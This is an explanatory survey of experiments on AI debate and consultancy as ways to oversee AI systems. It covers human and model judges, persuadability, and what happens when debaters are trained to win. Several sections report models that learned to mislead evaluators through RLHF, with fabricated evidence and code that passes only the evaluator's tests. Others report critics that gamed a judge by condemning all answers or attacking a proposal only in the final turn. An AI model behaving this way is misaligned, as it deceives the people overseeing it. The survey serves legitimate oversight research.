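Two experiments in 2022 compared debate with the judge alone and found no benefit. Both used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read each story and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three supporting passages. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the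 full story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the selected passages. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

The writers worked independently, so neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counterarguments. The better judges from a pilot answered each question twice, before and after reading the counterarguments, with up to five minutes each time. Their second answers were right 72.2 percent of the time with the arguments and 74.8 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers rated the arguments for correct answers as better on average, but reading the arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

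Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY stories but hid them from the judges, a setup called information asymmetry. Because the stories are fiction, the judges could hardly guess the answers, and in 91 percent of debates they began 45 to 55 percent confident in either one. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies.

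*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used AI debaters in a similar setup. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters didn't raise accuracy further.

### What the quotations contribute

Part of the gain over the judge alone comes from seeing pieces of the text. In the single-turn experiment, the selected passages helped judges, but the arguments didn't. When the story is hidden, the judge can see passages only through the debaters, so any benefit from reading them is credited to debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* acknowledges that the quotations also have to be genuine, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story.

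Quoting doesn't explain the gain over consultancy, because consultants could quote too. Michael and colleagues found that judges in human consultancies saw more of the story than judges in debates, 5.8 percent on average compared with 3.5 percent, but still did worse. They were missing the passages that a dishonest consultant had reason to hide. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent supplies that evidence, as the economic models of competing parties predict.

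These experiments are therefore a fair model of the dam dispute as long as it depends on a table and a note that someone can quote. They are a much weaker model of a dispute over whether an engineer's method suits the problem, because a quotation can't settle that.

Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in debates between people. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, a failure of findability. In 38 percent, the judge missed a clear argument, a failure of recognition. In 25 percent, the judge ended the debate after a single round, before anyone could reply. (Some verdicts had more than one cause.) The researchers find the first figure encouraging because better debaters would miss less evidence, but they note that dishonest debaters would improve too.

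### Better debaters

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 often reused quotations, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 74 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer, and 87 percent when it argued for the wrong one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60 percent of the time.

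Another project, in which people who couldn't program judged debates about computer code, ran into the same problem. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Experiments with such weak debaters can't show how well debate protects a judge from skilled deception.

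*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* made the debaters more persuasive. A model that could read the story wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most convincing. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent under consultancy and 48 percent without help.

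This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise, because the same increase in skill helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones. But choosing the best of 16 attempts optimizes a debater's arguments far less than training does. The models had also already been trained in ways that inclined them toward honesty, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the result would hold for deceptive models.

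### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people have strong feelings about, unlike the plot of an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge 121 fact-checked claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given it. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 percent before debate to 70.1 percent after it, but fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

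Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. The paper's summary makes debate sound much more useful to mainstream judges because it reports improvements of 15.2 points for them and 4.7 for skeptics. Those figures are the differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, and the skeptics' difference isn't statistically significant. The mainstream difference is large partly because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 39.5 percent of the time.

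*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used subjects that few people know well. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. The experiment had five conditions and 507 participants, and each judge went through these steps:

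1. She chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have developed supersonic aircraft.
2. She chose between two specific statements and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and gave up on the idea.
3. She read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in turns of up to 100 words, or questioned a single copy as a consultant.
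4. She answered the specific question again.

About half the judges began with the false general belief. Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 in consultancy, accuracy fell slightly from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

### What 57.6 percent means

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the final figure alone doesn't show that they did better than guessing. It also doesn't show that they ended up more accurate than the consultancy group, since groups this small often differ by nine points by chance.

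The direction in which judges changed their minds is better evidence. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35 percent) switched to the right answer. Of the 38 who were right, only 4 (11 percent) switched away from it. Judges changed their minds more often after consultancy, but those who started out right were about as likely to switch (44 percent) as those who started out wrong (41 percent).

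Two other groups also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Including them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. The gain is smaller than in the headline result, but with this many judges the final accuracy is clearly better than chance.

The judges' verdicts are still a weak signal for training. Accuracy among judges who began with the false general belief rose from 20 to 44 percent, so even after the debate their verdicts would reward a model more for defending the falsehood. Filtering verdicts by confidence helps somewhat. In a combined sample of judges who had seen debates, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61 to 74 percent. Raising the threshold to 85 added one more point and left only 28 percent of the verdicts.

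The judges also had less evidence than in the QuALITY experiments. In a sample debate about supersonic flight, one debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replies that nobody had developed aircraft capable of reliable supersonic flight. The judge has no certified quotations and may not look anything up, so unless she remembers Concorde, she has only the debaters' conflicting claims to judge by.

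The researchers also tested whether a debate corrects the broader misconception. They showed 89 people a debate on one question, then asked them a different question about the same topic, which they answered correctly 58.4 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the estimate ranges from 49 to 67 percent, so there may be no such effect.

All these judges weighed a free-form exchange as a whole, instead of ruling only on the last point of a narrowed dispute. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) focus on the free-form version in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

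### Combining several people's verdicts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* also sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. These groups existed only in the analysis. Under majority voting, their accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result in the human experiments. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer for only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting did.

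Discussion between judges did not improve their accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Would it be better to trust the model?

The table shows human judges' accuracy in five sets of debates. For the last two experiments, the column for the judge alone gives two figures, accuracy before debate and then accuracy before consultancy.

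| Experiment | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Not tested; confidence near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%; 61.4% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | 41.3%; 51.25% | 48.75% | 57.6% |

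The table leaves out the option of trusting the model's answer, which is what most people do when they use AI. The available figures suggest that this can be more accurate than judging a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, a model that could read the whole story answered 92.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 88 percent for human judges after a debate (on a somewhat different set of questions). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time before seeing any arguments, and participants would have been right far more often if they had copied its answer instead of judging the debates themselves.

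Rahman and colleagues' figures, when combined, imply that judges were right about 84 percent of the time after hearing a consultant who defended the truth, and about 37 percent after hearing one who defended a falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 70 percent of the time, their accuracy would also be 70 percent, the same as with debate. Debate would therefore beat a single adviser only if that adviser was wrong more than about three times in ten. In the usual form of consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time.

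These results don't make trust a substitute for oversight. The experimenters know how often these models are right because they have the answers. A supervisor asking about a dam doesn't know how often the model is right about such questions, and a model that has learned to deceive her could still be right on every question she can check.

Judges can also mix these strategies. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyze earlier results that seemed to favor a simple oversight method and point out that some people answer for themselves when they know the answer. If a study doesn't record what judges knew beforehand, the effect of that knowledge can look like a benefit of the method.

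### The same debates with model judges

Rahman and colleagues also gave their debates to model judges. Judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the participants themselves and 69.8 percent for models without a persona.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, model judges improved much less than people. Most models already had the relevant facts, so the arguments gave them less new information. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that just misses statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent, which is no better than chance.

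To create judges that were wrong at the start, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. With these assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with a false one, though neither change was significant. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see the truth.

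The researchers then had panels of three or seven model judges discuss each debate. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, minorities that were right changed their answer more often than minorities that were wrong. In panels of three, 25.8 percent of correct minorities abandoned the right answer, while 17.7 percent of incorrect minorities adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. The judges who were right had also been more confident before the discussion. Requiring panels of three to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

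The paper suggests that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but that goes further than the evidence. These judges discussed a question with no reward for exposing errors, and they mostly moved toward the majority view, whether it was right or wrong. The paper also notes that the models may simply have held the false beliefs more firmly.

The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which combined judges from different model families. In panels of seven, 11.1 percent of the minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer, while 27.8 percent of those with the false belief adopted one. The judges in these panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

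## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many experiments on debate use a weaker language model instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, models gave more than 75,000 verdicts, over a hundred times as many as people did. With that many verdicts, researchers can compare several kinds of task and change one detail of a debate at a time. The results also matter in their own right, because Irving and colleagues intended a model to judge most debates.

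But a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a person who knows less than the debaters. It often comes from the same family as the debaters and may share their blind spots. Its developers trained it mostly to answer questions rather than judge arguments, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests that this holds model judges back. The debaters are also far from superhuman at many tasks, so these experiments can't show whether people could follow a superhuman argument. The same paper warns that its setup differs in important ways from people overseeing superhuman AI.

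### Hidden texts and visible problems

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tested debate between language models on stories that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the tests to nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

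Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the text was hidden from the judge, and judges who could read the text themselves did better still. On the written tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't change significantly, and Gemma 7B did worse. Cutting the debates from three turns to one had no significant effect.

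The researchers also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When it had a text hidden from the judge, it chose correctly 88 percent of the time, but judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching form of debate, where an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones. This lowered their overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, because few of the choices were wrong. It may still be worthwhile for training, since a judge who approves a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

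### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues give the judge all the information the debaters have. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. After two more rounds of speeches, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

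The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For the label "correct", precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 60 percent of the solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 60 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, the average of 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

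Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 points (on a scale of 100) for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. For the stronger of two Qwen pairings it was 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge. The weaker Qwen pairing and a pairing of OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no significant change. Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the three pairings that gained, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy, while the share of right ones they rejected was about the same.

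Debate helped only when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge that saw only the solution. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good at this as the judge. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the pairings that gained, they nearly always had. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of these cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues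 treat the whole explanation as a hypothesis.

Their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, makes the judge's contribution look smaller. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often just "rubber stamping" the critic's view. In the pairings that gained, the judge's final macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have had nearly the same reward signal by using the critic's opinion alone.

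That shortcut is safe only if the critic has no incentive to mislead, and here it had none. One reader of the update objected that because the critic is free to agree with the proposer, the setup is "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that the format isn't adversarial and want to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial formats. Their results are good evidence that independent criticism improves grading, but much weaker evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a lie.

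The same reader worried that macro-F1 favors debate by rewarding judges who use both verdicts equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by saying "correct" half the time, but about 0.40 by saying it nine times in ten. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three original pairings that gained, so the improvement is real but smaller than the headline numbers.

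### What the rebuttals added

The update also adds three pairings on mathematics and gives macro-F1 with and without the later speeches:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
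| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

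In the three original pairings that gained, the whole improvement came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged 94 to 99 percent of the time. On mathematics, the weakest judge scored five points lower with full debate than with debate without rebuttals.

This is evidence against the length condition, at least for short free-form debates. The proofs rely on each round narrowing the dispute, but this format doesn't force debaters to do that. A critic who has found an input that breaks a program can also say so at once, whereas the challenger in the dam example needed a second turn because the defender had a plausible reply about aging concrete. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

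In the mathematics rows, one-sided argument also lowered the judges' scores. All three scored 7 to 11 points lower after a consultant defended the solution than after seeing the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by six points but did not beat the solution alone.

### Looking for the crux

Debaters could instead do the narrowing on purpose. Jiang and colleagues had pairs of strong models answer difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 questions where exactly one of the two was right. The models then acted as experts advising a weak judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, under four conditions:

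- Judge alone: the judge answers without help.
- Double consultancy: each expert makes its case over five turns without seeing the other's.
- Debate: the experts argue for five turns and can't change their answers.
- Disagreement resolution: each expert reads the other's argument, identifies the crux (the disputed premise or step behind the disagreement), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.

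Judges were right 19.6 percent of the time alone, 57.0 percent with double consultancy, 49.2 percent with debate and 62.1 percent with disagreement resolution.

Exactly one expert was right on every question, so a judge who picked one of the two answers at random would be right half the time. So the jump from 19.6 to 49.2 percent doesn't mean that the judges learned anything from debate. Debate also did worse than double consultancy, so on average letting the experts answer each other made the judges less accurate.

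The result for disagreement resolution is also of little use as evidence about judging, because the experts reached agreement on almost every question and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1 percent mostly measures how often the right expert persuaded the wrong one. A judge that always copied the stronger expert in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, though in practice it might not know which expert was stronger.

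The outcome also depended heavily on which models were arguing. The advantage over debate averaged 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 when GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o switched to the other expert's answer in 86 percent of its recorded decisions, and in about two fifths of those switches it gave up a correct answer. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better.

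Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and write that a dishonest one would be about equally dangerous in either format. That seems to understate the danger in disagreement resolution. A dishonest expert could refuse to change its position until its partner gave in, and the judge would then see two experts in agreement. In a debate, the opponent would still be objecting at the end.

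### Wider gaps between judge and debater

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how debate changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. Each model had a general ability rating from a public leaderboard and separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater.

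On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. This is encouraging because it suggests that a stronger debater doesn't mislead a judge more. One would also expect this result when the same model argues for both true and false answers, since greater skill helps both sides. Each set had only 20 questions, and the researchers prompted the models to debate instead of training them to win.

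Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the success of a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, much as in recursive reward modeling, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimate a 51.7 percent chance of success with debate, compared with 9 to 14 percent in three other games, such as finding a backdoor that a model has hidden in a program. They point out that debate looks far better only because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. If the trends hold, a judge that far behind would gain almost nothing from the debate.

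### Checking a few facts

In a small 2026 experiment, a judge gave worse verdicts when it could check some of the debaters' claims, as a supervisor who can't follow an argument might do. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries, using descriptions that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the description supported a given claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

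| Fact checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge's new mistakes came mainly from bad answers by the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the fact-checker answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. A better fact-checker would prevent many of these mistakes.

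The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. It picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, had it confirmed, and concluded that the whole argument was sound. The dam's supervisor could make the same mistake by confirming the strength of the original test cylinders, which nobody disputes.

These debaters weren't very good at lying, since the larger judge was right 98 percent of the time without any facts. The rise in errors might be smaller or larger with more skillful debaters. The 20-check result is also less certain than the others because it comes from only 39 debates, and the others come from 318 each.

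### Persuadable judges

Legal cases have arguments on both sides and often no agreed correct answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model configurations then decided the cases, each time reading the facts and one argument per side, with the two arguments written by different models.

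Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time.

These figures don't measure error, because experienced judges had split over every case and there was no agreed answer to check the models against. A stronger advocate may win by raising a good point that the judge would otherwise have overlooked, which is the reason for hearing arguments. Suttle and Lillis found some sign that the content of the arguments mattered. When they gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it won slightly more often against a copy of itself without the summary, in all eight comparisons.

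A judge that is hard to persuade may be a bad one. GPT-5-nano, with reasoning set to the minimum, had the lowest average persuadability of the 20 judges. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict 58 percent of the time. When it heard only the side it had first decided against, it changed its mind in about four fifths of trials. It seemed hard to persuade when it heard both sides because it couldn't tell which argument was better.

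Being swayed by order is a clearer fault in a judge than being open to persuasion, because the order has nothing to do with the merits of a case. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its verdict in 11 percent of trials when the order changed.

Suttle also worries about fairness, telling Legal Futures that persuadable judges favor whoever can afford the best advocates. Debate training largely avoids that problem if two copies of one model argue against each other. The judge then needs to be persuadable, but more easily by true arguments than by false ones. Researchers can't test for this using cases without an agreed answer.

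## What happens when models are trained to win over the judge

Training teaches a model to exploit a judge's predictable errors, even rare ones, because the model earns a reward whenever it hits on one. Suppose 5 percent of a model's wrong answers would fool the judge. If the model writes 20 wrong answers and submits the one she likes best, the chance of fooling her rises to 64 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), assuming the answers are independent. Reinforcement learning involves many thousands of attempts, and a trick that works on one question may work on the next. Models of biased judges predict this problem, and researchers have now measured it.

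### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer QuALITY questions with supporting arguments and another to write programs. They rewarded the models using automatic stand-ins for human approval, such as a reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, during which they could read the story, or ten minutes for each program.

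| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before. In the second row, evaluators did worse than a coin flip.

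On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple test inputs, which the programs passed. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program.

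The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

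### The first trained debaters

Nobody in that experiment argued against the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had trained debaters in 2023, using QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote an opening statement, with no replies. The debaters became more convincing, and a judge model trained alongside them on the correct answers improved from 73.1 to 77.7 percent accuracy. But for any given judge, stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts.

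In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers first trained the judge on human verdicts, because the original version agreed 72 percent of the time with a consultant, a model that argues one side without an opponent. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, and training favored the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training consultants in the same way did not improve the judge's accuracy.

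By the end of training, debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as at the start, while consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of the training judge.

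Rebuttal contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68 percent of the time with one consultant, 75 percent with double consultancy and 77 percent with debate. The judge was just as accurate in single-turn debates, where neither side could reply.

The researchers assigned the sides in these debates, so half the speeches defended a false answer no matter how well the model had learned. This setup tests whether verdicts stay accurate as debaters improve. Testing the training condition requires letting a model choose its own answers and measuring how often they are true.

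### Choosing the best of twenty

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated such a test without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 52,000 texts per problem. A weaker model judged them. The group then selected the solution that the judge rated highest out of as many as 20. The main results cover 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs.

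On the programming problems, selection without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy and also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so selecting for a weak judge's approval isn't always harmful.

Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. When the proposer could think for as long as a full debate, debate still did better on programs and puzzles, though not on proofs.

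Making the critic more persuasive had almost no effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques worked about as well as using an ordinary one. In a follow-up comment, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while picking the harshest usually added little.

One published example shows that a critic can win with a bad argument for the right conclusion. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the center. The formula was wrong, since it gives 6 for a star with two outer points and the correct answer is 5. One critic tried this case and mistakenly calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. Another critic mistakenly calculated 4, which disagreed with the formula, and the judge put the chance at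 about zero.

The correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one outer point. Each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average. The judge reached the correct verdict after reading a miscalculation stated with confidence, and training on that verdict would reward the miscalculation.

Selection also treats each problem separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on every problem, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. A model can learn such a trick during training.

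### Critics that attacked correct answers

Another team did train both sides in 2026. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, proposed and criticized solutions to competition mathematics problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then gave a final reply.

The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, more than when the judge read only the proposal but less than when the researchers rewarded true answers. After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. It also learned to call a proposal correct in its first speech and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

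Answers could improve while verdicts got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20 percent of correct attempts and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half the attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.125. Correct attempts earn 0.2 on average and become more likely, while wrong ones earn 0.05 and become less likely. The proposer can therefore keep learning from a judge that rejects most correct attempts, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often.

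The researchers blamed the rules of the game, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the proposal, not for honesty, and let it speak last. They describe the run as an illustration because it used one random seed and they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the comparison prompts. With a stronger judge, a copy of Qwen3 itself, the same behavior appeared more slowly.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

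Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and the judge held up much better. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- Solution only: the judge reads the generator's solution.
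- Critique: the judge also reads the critic's reply.
- Critique and rebuttal: the generator answers the critic before the judge votes.
- True answers: a program compares the final answer with the known one, and there is no judge.

They detected judge hacking by tracking the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

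TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts and FN the number of right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

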